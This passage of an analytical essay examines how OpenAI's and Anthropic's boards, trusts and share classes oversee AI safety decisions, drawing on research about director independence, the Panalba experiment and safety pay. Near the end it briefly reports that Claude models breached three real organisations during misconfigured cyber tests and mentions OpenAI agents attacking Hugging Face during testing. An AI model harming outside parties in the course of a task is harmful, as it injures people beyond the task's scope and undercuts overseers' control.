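The foundation can replace the PBC's directors, but nearly all of the foundation's own directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they would be voting on whether to replace themselves. Shareholders are even less likely to intervene. Suing over the balancing duty requires a 2% stake, which was worth about $15 billion if the foundation's 26% was worth $200 billion. An investor with that much at risk would seldom go to court to slow OpenAI down.

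An initial public offering could reopen the whole agreement. Fried told Gioino that if the structure lowered OpenAI's share price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the terms. OpenAI was reportedly planning to go public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain calls on it to confirm in advance that the foundation's Class N shares and the committee's contractual rights will remain in place afterward. The attorneys general would have the most influence just before the offering, when OpenAI would badly want a quick answer.

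### Whether the law should require a safety committee

OpenAI created its safety committee, and two state officials insisted that the company keep it. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), a study of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by two law professors, concludes that AI start-ups have invented structures full of conflicts to deal with safety. It proposes that legislators amend corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board.

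The audit committee that stock exchanges already require is a good precedent. A similar rule for AI would make somebody on the board responsible for reading the test results. It would also apply equally to competitors, which partly answers Tallarita's concern that a strict company falls behind a lax one. Directors would find it harder to claim that they had never thought about safety, which would strengthen the duty to monitor.

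The main objection is that a committee does not change whom its members serve. At an ordinary corporation, the members could still approve the $10 billion release after a careful discussion. OpenAI's committee differs because its members must put the mission first. That rule matters more than the committee itself, and a law that required only the committee would leave it out.

Founder control causes a similar problem, since Musk would in effect choose who sat on SpaceX's safety committee. The law could require members whom the founder cannot appoint or remove, but someone else would then have to choose them, and legislators would intervene much more deeply in a private company.

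A developer that disliked Delaware's version of the requirement could also avoid it by reincorporating in Texas or Nevada, though a federal law would be harder to escape. A rule limited to start-ups would miss Google and Meta, whose models can be just as dangerous.

Boeing's expert safety committee did not prevent the door plug accident, which suggests that a mandatory committee could also become a formality. The proposal still seems worth adopting as a minimum, because it costs little and some boards would otherwise have nobody assigned to the subject. Its effect would depend on what the law required companies to tell the committee. If OpenAI had been under a 24-hour rule like Boeing's, and staff had recognised the July 4 crash as serious, its committee could have heard about the crash two days before the tests restarted.

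## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's directors and owns about a quarter of the company, so its wealth grows with OpenAI's. Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gave a similar power to people with no financial stake in the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors and holds one special share that pays it nothing. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the company gave its founders a majority of the votes on most other matters. The trust's ability to restrain the company depends largely on what would happen if the founders opposed the trust.

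### Why Anthropic set up the trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), so its directors may accept lower profits for safety. The founders thought this freedom was not enough, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares. In its 2023 announcement of the trust, Anthropic argued that customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harm it does them, but the general public cannot. The larger a company's negative externalities are, the less an ordinary board will protect outsiders, and Anthropic expected AI to have unusually large ones.

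Anthropic's solution was to create "a different kind of stockholder". A new class of stock, Class T, lets the trust elect and remove some of the directors, who then have a reason to care about the trust's opinion. The trust began with one of five seats. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the company's outside lawyers on the project, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it was to gain a second and then a third as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The company also created a board seat for its newer investors.

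The slow start gave the company time to correct mistakes in the trust's design. Anthropic also chose it because it believed that a young company works best with few people to consult and needs more checks as its effects on society grow. It called the trust an experiment and did not yet recommend it to others.

Anthropic expected the trust to concentrate on extreme events and not to interfere with ordinary commercial decisions. For example, the trust could make sure the company's leaders had good reason to test models for catastrophic risks, or to protect the models from foreign governments' hackers, before trying to be first to market. According to Parallax's *The Trust*, an anonymous blog post, the trust gained its majority on the board on April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, joined.

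### How the trust chooses its members and what they can learn

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. The trustees now elect their own successors. They must first consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but need not follow them. Terms last one year so that trustees regularly reassess one another. This makes it easy to drop a trustee who does no work or one who objects too often.

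The five original trustees included Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND. Only one of the five, the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah, remained when Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined. Anthropic listed the other two trustees at that point as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. The trust then had four trustees, one fewer than it is designed to have.

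None of the four trustees made a career of studying how people might lose control of AI systems. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees can recognise a capable director without technical expertise, but they would need it more for their other task, advising the board and executives on critical decisions about AI's risks.

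Trustees receive no shares. They reportedly earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, although Parallax claims they draw no salary. If the reported figure is right, a trustee who falls out with the other trustees could lose that income, but the company cannot end the payments by voting the trustee out.

Trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding effort far out of proportion to the benefit. It must also give the trust advance notice of some major board actions. These are much better terms than OpenAI's directors had in 2023. But the right to ask is of little use when trustees don't know there is something to ask about, such as a failed test.

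Anthropic can go to court to enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of its shareholders that have held a large enough stake for long enough. Those investors might sue trustees for being too cautious, but members of the public endangered by careless trustees have no similar right. Anthropic also lacks the kind of supervision that two state attorneys general exercise over OpenAI, because no charity controls it.

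### Who has the votes since the flotation

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, which would make Anthropic the most valuable public benefit corporation in the world. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and Mowshowitz describe five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share in profits |
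|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of four directors | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and a charitable fund | Almost nothing | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |

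General matters include the election of the other three directors and most shareholder proposals. Each founder has one vote within Founder LLC and the majority decides, so any four founders can direct the whole 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

The founders also own Class A shares, which give each of them about 1.6% of all votes after the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: Shares of founders and insiders*. Together with the Class F share, the seven founders therefore control about 61% of the general votes. Their combined share is close to Mark Zuckerberg's estimated share at Meta, but it is divided among seven people.

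Anthropic's prospectus also states that the founders' voting power does not depend on their economic stake and that no new share issue can dilute it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The founders will own about 22% of the Class A shares. Anthropic's leaders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If all seven founders did so, they would own about 4.5% of the Class A shares and still have 50.1% of the votes.

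Critics of founder control usually dislike such a gap, because someone with a small stake loses little if the company does badly. The gap looks better from the public's point of view. A founder who has given away most of his shares gains less from a launch that is profitable for the company and dangerous for everyone else. He also loses less if the launch destroys the company, but the threat of that loss does little to prevent a disaster that mainly harms outsiders.

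Under Anthropic's plans, once most of the founders have left, the Class F share will disappear and the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms. The trust would then have more influence than anyone else. Even if the trust's Class T stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the company's rules on its public benefit.

The trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the resulting exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. She is the company's president, chairs its board and is the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The harm is probably small, because the trust can choose its four directors whatever the committee recommends. A majority of the board is independent by Nasdaq's definition, as are all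 the members of the audit and pay committees.

### If the trust wanted a new chief executive

The trust cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive directly. A company spokesperson said in 2023 that it "could not remove the CEO or President" even after it had elected most of the board, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the prospectus. But a majority of the board can dismiss the chief executive, so the trustees could ask their four directors to remove Dario Amodei, and could replace any director who refused.

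The trust would therefore prevail at first, but only if all its directors voted together. If one refused, the trust would have to replace that director before it could act. Mowshowitz also describes one of the four seats as "trickier" than the others, so the trust may have less freedom in filling it. Its directors would also need their own informed reasons, beyond the trust's instructions, for thinking that a new chief executive would be better for the company and its mission.

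Amodei could then try to reverse the decision. The founders cannot vote out the trust's directors in an ordinary election, but Mowshowitz concludes that they can overrule the trust if enough employees join them. The founders, who include the heads of computing and science, could also leave. In 2023, OpenAI's directors gave in within days when nearly all of the staff threatened to go.

According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and customers during OpenAI's crisis that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. He had a good case then, because the trust elected only one of the five directors. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a similar crisis was possible. Now that the trust elects a majority, her view is more convincing.

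### If outside shareholders wanted a faster release

If the board delayed a profitable model for six months and every outside shareholder objected, they would lose any vote by about 61% to 39%. They could not replace any director, and Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they cannot change the outcome of an election "regardless of how they vote". Amazon and Google could not help them, because their Class N shares carry almost no votes.

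Going public made it easier for shareholders to sue the directors for giving too little weight to profit, but directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest would almost certainly win. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, so investors could hardly claim to be surprised.

Investors have more influence through the share price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some may value the company at less because it is a public benefit corporation. A low share price would make raising money more expensive and reduce employees' wealth. Anthropic can resist this pressure for a while because it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026.

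Anthropic's cloud computing bills are a bigger problem. It owes around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years under agreements, most of which it cannot cancel, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, although it was growing very fast.

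A company that has promised this much money cannot easily leave a finished model unsold. The founders might therefore choose to release it early without being outvoted. This would be amoral drift, and the founders' 50.1% does not prevent it. Amazon and Google have no vote, just as Microsoft had none at OpenAI in 2023, but they are in an especially strong position because they supply much of the computing power as well as owning shares.

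### If the founders and the trust disagreed about a release

If tests showed that a new model could break into hospital networks, the founders might believe the safeguards were good enough while the trustees did not. Stokel-Walker writes that the prospectus does not make it immediately clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule that the decision must go to the board.

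Without such a rule, the executives can release the model unless the board stops them. The founders could therefore go ahead if the directors didn't hear about the test in time. If they did hear in time, the trust's four directors could order the company to wait. The trustees cannot give that order themselves. If their directors supported the release, the trustees would first have to replace at least some of them, which they probably couldn't do before the launch.

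If the board stopped the release, the founders could comply, try to persuade the directors or ask employees to help them overrule the trust. Their majority of the general votes would not be enough to overrule it, because it lets them elect only three directors.

The trustees could also become less cautious than the founders. They choose their own successors, so in ten years the trust might be run by people who care much less about catastrophic risk. If the trust's directors wanted a launch and the founders wanted to wait, the founders could delay it only as long as the board let them keep their jobs.

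The division of power protects the company's mission better than it protects any particular decision. Under Delaware law, a change to the charter normally needs approval from the board and then the shareholders. The directors elected by the trust can refuse at the first stage, and the founders can refuse at the second. Elon Musk's xAI had no similar independent group that could refuse when it quietly gave up its status as a public benefit corporation.

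### Who can now overrule the trust

Under the 2023 documents, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust, or take away its powers, without the trustees' consent. Anthropic designed the required majority to rise as the trust gained seats, because it expected that by then it would have learned from experience and its technology would be more dangerous. A smaller majority could make changes if the trustees agreed.

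Fortune (2026) calls this power, which Fried and Reiter counted in Anthropic's favour, a "kill switch".

The trust can still be overruled after the flotation, but outside investors no longer seem able to do it by themselves. Mowshowitz says the founders and employees can do it together. Stokel-Walker says any change to the structure would be very difficult because it needs substantial agreement among several parties. Whether the trustees face a realistic threat of being overruled depends on how many employees would have to agree.

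Employees vote through their Class E shares, which Mowshowitz reports they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Employees who plan to keep less of the money therefore have more of the votes. This is a clever response to what happened at OpenAI, where many of the employees who demanded Sam Altman's return were about to make a fortune from their shares.

The rule reduces employees' financial interest but does not remove it. Someone who has promised $10 million of stock to a malaria charity still wants the stock to rise. Employees also work for the founders and may admire them. If the founders and most of the staff were sure that a model was safe and only the trustees disagreed, the trust could lose its power in the case it was created for.

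### The safety and risk committee

Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, are the two members of the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board. Narasimhan's drug industry experience is relevant because a drug company has to prove to regulators that a product is safe before selling it. But neither man is an AI researcher, so they depend on staff or outside experts to tell them whether a test was sound. They also have to agree, since neither can outvote the other.

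OpenAI's committee has a written right to halt a release. Frazier's remark about the prospectus suggests that Anthropic's board has no equally explicit right. Its directors can stop a release by majority vote, but only if they raise the question themselves.

*The Filing*, a blog post on thesythesis.ai, claims that the trust can ask for an external review of the company's risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models, but the post is a weak source. This power would be valuable to trustees who are not AI specialists, because an outside expert could tell them what the executives had missed, but a review would not help if the report left the problem out.

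The ban on owning shares covers the trustees but not the directors they elect. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, has a small holding. Financial Express reports that a charitable fund he established may buy up to $300 million more, and describes a proposed $3 million purchase involving Liddell. Some of the directors who would vote on a launch therefore have their own shares to consider, unlike the trustees.

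### The Pentagon dispute and other decisions of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, responded by sanctioning the company under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Such laws are meant to keep unreliable suppliers out of government systems. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that a federal court in California ruled on August 27 that the department's designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation.

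Anthropic risked government business, and possibly other customers, to keep these two restrictions. This is good evidence that the company will sometimes accept a commercial cost for its principles, but much weaker evidence that the trust works, because Anthropic's leaders themselves wanted to keep the restrictions and nobody had to overrule them.

But the company loosened its safety policy that same month. The new version, in effect from February 24, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Parallax points out that the trust's directors were not yet a majority of the board. By its dates, they became one seven weeks later, so they could not have blocked the change on their own.

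Since April they have had enough votes to ask for the pledge to be restored. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic still will not slow its development alone and plans to automate more of its own AI research. By his account, the company believes it would otherwise lose to competitors. A board can agree with that strategy and still serve the mission if it thinks the public is safer with Anthropic at the front of AI development, but the same argument could justify almost any release.

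In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company later wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. As at OpenAI, the harm came from tests rather than a product launch. The trust's right to advance notice would not have helped, because it covers certain actions by the board, and test configurations do not go to the board for approval.

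As reported, none of these episodes involved the trust's directors imposing a decision on founders who disagreed. Such a decision would clearly demonstrate the trust's influence.

### Too weak, too strong or too close to the founders

Early critics feared that the trust had no real power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized Anthropic for not publishing the trust's founding agreement or even the size of the supermajority that could override the trust. The essay argued that this was a bad sign, because publication would do the company little harm unless the details were embarrassing. It suggested that Anthropic could at least let an auditor read the agreement and publish an opinion.

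This was a fair complaint, although companies also keep agreements private out of habit or because their investors want it. The flotation has answered part of it, as the trust has its majority and the prospectus describes the shares' powers. But the essay was right to concentrate on the override, because the trust's power to elect most of the board is only as secure as the easiest way to remove it.

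By contrast, Fried and Reiter worry that guardians such as the trustees may do too much at investors' expense. If outside investors can no longer end the trust, they have to rely on the founders to do it. The founders hold shares worth tens of billions of dollars, so they would probably try if the trustees were wrecking the company. That gives investors some protection, but only while the founders and investors want the same thing.

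The most recent criticism is that the founders have entrenched themselves. Protos complains that public shareholders must trust the seven founders' judgment and can never vote to remove them from control. Anthropic concedes much of this. According to UA.News, citing CNBC, the company warns in its prospectus that the structure could make an unwanted merger or the removal of directors more difficult, and that the founders and the trust may have different interests from other shareholders.

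Anthropic defends the arrangement by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". A better argument is that the arrangement keeps a careless buyer from acquiring a dangerous technology. The arrangement also spreads power more widely than SpaceX's structure does. At Anthropic, four of the seven founders must agree before they can use the Class F votes, and even all seven cannot fill a majority of the board.

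However, the seven founders are too closely connected to count as seven independent checks. They left OpenAI together and have worked closely ever since, and two of them are siblings. Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and relying on the founders is a similar gamble. The gamble is reasonable only if the trustees would stand up to the founders, whose company chose the first trustees.

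Anthropic could rely less on people's character by adopting a written rule that the board must vote before the company releases any model above a stated level of danger. The rule could also require executives to send the test results to the directors and trustees two weeks before the vote. The founders could still argue for a release, but they could not go ahead without asking the board.

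## What moves directors: evidence on independence, assigned duties and pay

A company cannot count on finding directors of strong character, but it can decide who appoints them, what duty to give them and how to pay them. Researchers have studied all three choices, mostly at ordinary companies and in classrooms. Their results suggest that public safety depends less on directors' independence from executives than on what duty directors believe they have and who decides whether they keep their seats.

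### Directors who joined after the chief executive

The stock exchanges define independence by jobs, family ties and payments. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) uses timing instead, and calls directors co-opted if they joined the board after the current chief executive took office. The chief executive probably had a say in their appointment, and they may feel loyal in return.

The study covered companies in the S&P 1500, an index of US companies that excludes the smallest, from 1996 to 2010. On the average board, 69% of directors were independent in the usual sense, but 47% of all directors had joined under the current chief executive, as had about half of the independent ones.

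A chief executive is normally more likely to be dismissed after the company's shares do badly. Coles and colleagues found that this link was almost two-thirds weaker when the proportion of co-opted directors, those who joined under the current chief executive, was one standard deviation above average. On a board of ten, that means about eight co-opted directors instead of five. When all the directors were co-opted, bad returns hardly affected the chance of dismissal. A one-standard-deviation increase in co-option was also associated with 7% higher pay for the chief executive, or about $345,000 a year. The usual measure of independence explained little about either dismissals or pay.

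These are correlations, which can arise without one thing causing the other. Suppose a chief executive is excellent and stays for 15 years. Most of the board will turn over in that time, so she will have a co-opted board. Sensible directors would not dismiss her over one bad year. Her board would look captured even though it had judged her correctly.

Coles and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing each company with itself over time, and by removing the part of co-option that a chief executive's years in office could explain. The link to dismissals remained, although in one of the strictest tests it was no longer statistically significant. They also used the exchanges' requirement, from 2002, that boards have a majority of independent directors, which forced some companies to appoint new directors while a chief executive was already in office. That raised co-option for a reason that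 had little to do with how good the chief executive was, and the results were broadly the same. But other governance reforms arrived at the same time, and their effects are hard to separate.

The measure of dismissal is also rough. Companies often describe firings as resignations, so the researchers counted every chief executive who left before age 60 as dismissed, including some who must have left for better jobs.

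Later research on co-option is mixed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025) reports that co-opted directors have become more common since 2002 and argues that they can worsen conflicts between managers and owners. *The bright side of co-opted boards* suggests that these boards encourage innovation, because managers worry less about losing their jobs if a new idea fails. The same protection could help a chief executive who wants to delay a dangerous model even though the delay would disappoint investors. But a loyal board makes it easier for chief executives to do whatever they already want to do, which is good for the public only if they are careful.

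The measure uses the date a director joined as a proxy for who chose them, which is what matters. This works badly at a company whose founder still runs it. Nearly every outside director of such a company joined after the chief executive, so nearly all of them count as co-opted. The measure treats the directors whom Anthropic's trust elected the same as any whom Dario Amodei might have picked himself.

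### Independent boards in the financial crisis

Coles and colleagues tested whether directors protect shareholders from executives. Evidence from the 2007–08 financial crisis is closer to the problem of AI, because banks' risks fell on lenders and taxpayers as well as shareholders.

Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, studied 296 banks, insurers and brokerages in 30 countries, each with more than $10 billion in assets. They counted any director who was not a full-time employee as independent, a much looser test than the New York Stock Exchange's. The average firm's shares lost 29% between January 2007 and September 2008, and firms with more independent boards tended to do worse. A share of independent directors 10 percentage points higher was associated with a return about 4 percentage points lower. Martins and Mateus found the same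 pattern at 72 listed European banks.

Erkens and colleagues tested whether the explanation was that outside directors had encouraged more risk-taking before the crisis. They found no clear link between board independence and either share price swings or estimates of each firm's chance of default. Firms in which large funds owned more of the shares did take more risk.

Independent boards differed from others by raising new capital once the crisis had begun. Selling new shares at a very low price hurts existing shareholders but gives a bank more money to pay its debts. When firms announced these sales, their shares dropped about 2.3% more than the market over three days, while the cost of insuring their debt against default fell. When the researchers left out the 57 firms that had raised capital, the link between independence and poor returns was no longer significant. Firms that raised capital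 also seem to have been more likely to survive the crisis.

This is some of the best evidence that outside directors will make a company safer at its shareholders' expense. But it is only a correlation, and regulators may have put more pressure on the same firms. The researchers also do not claim to know how much capital banks should have raised. An earlier draft with a slightly larger sample, *Corporate Governance in the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*, also found that firms with more independent boards were more likely to replace their chief executives after large losses.

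The timing is less encouraging for AI, because independent directors acted after the losses had started and their firms were no less risky beforehand. A bank can repair some of the damage by selling shares during a crisis, but an AI developer may have no such option once it has lost control of a model.

### The Panalba experiment

The effect of a director's duty is hard to isolate using statistics from real boards, because companies that impose different duties differ in many other ways. *Social Irresponsibility in Management* (Armstrong, 1977) avoided this problem with a role-play. Between 1972 and 1977, almost 2,000 people in ten countries acted as company boards in small groups. Most were management students, and some were executives on training courses.

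J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School based the case on Panalba, a real antibiotic sold by the drug company Upjohn. Players learned that the drug was causing an estimated 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year. Competitors' drugs worked as well and cost about the same, without the serious side effects. A panel of scientists had unanimously recommended a ban, and the US drug regulator was about to impose one. But Panalba brought in $18 million a year, or 12% of Upjohn's US income, and bad publicity was unlikely to hurt the company's other products.

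Each group had 45 minutes to choose one of five options. The most responsible was to recall the drug immediately, and the least responsible was to keep marketing it as effectively as possible while taking legal and political action to block the ban. The options in between included selling the remaining stock and carrying on until the ban took effect.

In Armstrong's invented estimates, a recall would cost shareholders $20 million and employees $2 million. Blocking the ban would cost shareholders only $4 million, but would cost customers $33.8 million in uncompensated deaths and illnesses. That would therefore save shareholders $16 million but raise the total loss from $22 million to about $38 million. In the earlier example of the $10 billion AI release, shareholders also gain less than society loses.

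Armstrong then varied what players knew about whom they served. One group received no instruction about this. A second learned that the board had resolved in 1950 to represent shareholders and maximise profits. A third learned that the board had resolved to consider everyone who contributed to the company, including customers and employees. In the fourth version, representatives of customers, employees, suppliers and the local community sat on the board. Players in the third and fourth versions also saw the estimated losses to customers and employees.

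| Whom the board served | Groups | Fought the ban | Chose a middle option | Recalled the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 57 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Shareholders | 41 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| All contributors, by resolution | 57 | 23% | 65% | 12% |
| All contributors, with representatives on the board | 59 | 22% | 49% | 29% |

Players who received no instructions behaved almost exactly like those told to serve shareholders, so they seem to have already seen that as a director's job. Yet of 268 players Armstrong questioned beforehand, 76% said that as managers they would consider all the groups involved. In a separate survey, 97% of respondents called blocking the ban irresponsible, and only 2% said they would have done it as chairman. A company that asks board candidates whether they would put safety first will therefore learn very little from their answers.

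Armstrong showed some of the groups that had received no instruction what customers would lose, and they were no less likely to fight the ban than groups that saw only the shareholders' losses. He concluded that the wider duty and the figures on customers' losses made a significant difference only when combined. For an AI developer, this suggests that sending safety test results to directors who think they work for shareholders may change few votes, and that a duty to the public may not help much if directors never see the results.

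The experiment has several weaknesses. Nobody's money, job or life was at stake, and the players were a convenience sample rather than real directors. Telling players that their board had resolved to consider customers comes close to telling them what to do, although most still did not recall the drug. The version with representatives also removed company insiders who had initially favoured Panalba, so their absence may partly explain the improvement.

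Even so, the difference is very large. Armstrong found that the results did not differ significantly by nationality or age. Upjohn itself chose to fight the ban. It had to take Panalba off the US market in 1970 but kept selling it abroad.

The results give reason for caution about what a wider duty can achieve. Even with a customers' representative in the room, 71% of boards left a deadly and unnecessary drug on sale in some way. Armstrong also limited the duty to groups that contribute to the company, and told players not to serve society in general. Patients in a hospital that an AI model shuts down may have no connection with the model's developer, in which case this kind of duty would not cover them.

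### Real directors and real incentives

Experienced directors might behave better than students, but they also know more about what could get them sued. In an experiment with directors, Rose (2007, *Corporate Directors and Social Responsibility*) found that they understood the ethical side of their decisions but sometimes chose what they could defend legally over their own ethics. They did so because they believed the law required them to maximise shareholder value by any legal course of action. Rose concluded that more ethics teaching would do little to change this.

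The experiment had only 34 participants, so it cannot show how common the belief is. But the belief is stricter than the law, since the business judgment rule also protects directors who refuse a profitable release. Directors who do not know this may approve a release they would have liked to stop. A board could correct this misunderstanding in one meeting with a good lawyer.

Rose's result also makes OpenAI's mission-first rule for safety decisions more promising, because under the rule the choice that is easiest to defend legally should also be the safer one. This depends on directors seeing the rule as a real obligation, which they probably won't if their lawyers describe it as a formality.

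A duty may have much less effect when it conflicts with financial incentives. Fischer and co-authors ran a laboratory experiment in which some participants had a duty, modelled on German company law, to consider other people's interests. The duty could not overcome material incentives, and it did not make people more considerate even when they had no incentive to be selfish.

That conflicts with Armstrong's finding, most likely because the two experiments were designed differently. Armstrong's players had no money at stake, argued face to face and saw detailed losses for each group. A general charter clause is closer to what Fischer and co-authors tested, while a specific duty, with figures in front of the directors and someone in the room to speak for the people at risk, is closer to Armstrong's Panalba experiment.

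### Whether legal form has changed what AI companies do

The legal forms of the leading AI developers amount to a real-world version of Armstrong's instructions. Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic by checking each company's conduct against its stated mission. OpenAI has changed its legal form twice, so she can also compare its conduct over time.

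All three companies claim, in very similar words, to be building AI for the benefit of humanity, so their mission statements reveal little. Lévesque's explanation is that they all put money first because AI is expensive. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A company that spends this much has to keep investors interested, whatever its charter requires.

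The explanation is convincing, but three companies are too few to show that legal form makes no difference. All three compete for the same customers, staff and computing power, and that competition could hide a smaller effect of legal form. Their founders also chose these structures. If cautious founders choose unusual structures, good behaviour might come from the founders rather than the structure, and any bad behaviour might have been worse without it.

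The comparison also depends on which decisions outsiders can see. They can see when a launch goes ahead, but they may never learn that a board delayed one. They know almost nothing, for example, about the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested. Anthropic's refusal to drop its restrictions on military use is a public case of a company risking revenue for its principles, so Lévesque's claim that financial interest wins every such conflict is too strong, and it would be easier to defend the claim that it usually wins.

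A better test would compare similar decisions. Researchers could track how long each company waited to release a model after finding a dangerous ability in it, and what the company fixed in the meantime. They would need test dates and results that the companies mostly keep private.

### Why it is hard to pay people for safety

If market pressure is the problem, a company could try to offset it with pay. Tallarita called for such incentives after OpenAI's crisis. But he and Lucian Bebchuk, another Harvard law professor, have found that companies struggle to advance social goals through existing pay schemes, as Gatti notes in Jotwell.

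One reason is that a safety bonus is small compared with the gains from shares. In Coles and colleagues' sample, the average chief executive earned $4.9 million a year and became about $789,000 richer each time the share price rose by 1%. Suppose a board makes a tenth of that annual pay, $490,000, depend on safety. The $10 billion release would raise the developer's value by 2%, which would bring this chief executive about $1.6 million, but the release also carries a 1% chance of wiping out the company, which lowers the expected gain to roughly $0.8 million. Even if approving the release meant losing the whole safety bonus, the chief executive would still expect to gain about $300,000. The founders of today's AI companies own far more stock than this, so a bonus would matter even less to them.

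In practice, the chief executive would probably keep the bonus too. If the board pays it for every year without a disaster, a release with a 1% risk lowers the expected bonus by only 1%, or $4,900. The board also cannot learn much from the outcome, because a company will usually avoid disaster whether or not it reduces the risk. A company that makes ten releases with a 1% risk each has about a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, and one that cuts the risk of each release to 0.1% has a 99% chance.

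Boards therefore have to reward something they can count, and staff then work towards that measure. A bonus for fewer reported incidents gives staff a reason to report fewer. A bonus for the number of tests encourages them to run easy ones, and a bonus for fixing weaknesses quickly encourages them to choose those that are quick to fix. A target based on harm from released models would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were still in testing.

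Rewarding good information would do less damage. A board could pay the head of safety more for finding serious problems before an outsider does, but not for the number of problems found. Someone would still have to judge which problems were serious, and executives who want to launch should not make that judgment.

A clawback rule would also let the board take back past pay if a release later proved reckless, which suits dangers that take years to appear. But *Not clawing the hand that feeds you* reports that co-opted boards are less likely to adopt these rules, especially when the company is more likely to have to use them.

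### Shares, a fee or nothing for a safety director

Unlike an executive, a safety director does not need a reward for making the company grow. The table shows how the $10 billion release, with its 2% gain and 1% risk of ruin, would affect a director under several forms of pay.

| What the director holds | Expected change in the director's wealth from approving |
|---|---|
| $5 million of shares | +$50,000 |
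| A fee of $300,000 a year for five more years | −$15,000 |
| No pay and no shares | $0 |
| $5 million of the company's bonds | −$50,000 |

Companies pay directors in shares because it makes them work harder for shareholders, but it also gives a safety director a reason to approve a release that would badly harm society. Requiring the director to hold the shares for ten years would give them more reason to consider dangers that develop slowly, but not harm to people outside the company.

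A fixed fee gives the director a small reason to be careful, since it stops if the company collapses. It also pays for the many hours needed to read test results. But the desire to keep the fee may discourage the director from refusing the release. If refusing raises the chance of losing the seat by 20 percentage points, it costs the director an expected $300,000, far more than any figure in the table.

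An unpaid director doesn't have to worry about losing pay. But few people can afford to do this work properly without pay, and those who can are often wealthy, with investments elsewhere. An unpaid director also has little to lose by skipping the reading.

Directors are rarely paid in bonds, but the banking evidence suggests why bonds might suit a safety director. Lenders gained when banks raised capital at shareholders' expense, because lenders care more about a company's survival than its growth. A director who held bonds would share that priority. Like the other forms of pay, though, bonds reflect only harm to the company, so a disaster that killed many people but left the developer solvent would cost a bondholder very little.

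A fixed fee seems the best of these choices, provided that the executives cannot end it. It leaves directors who already care about safety free to act on that concern, although it will not make any director braver.

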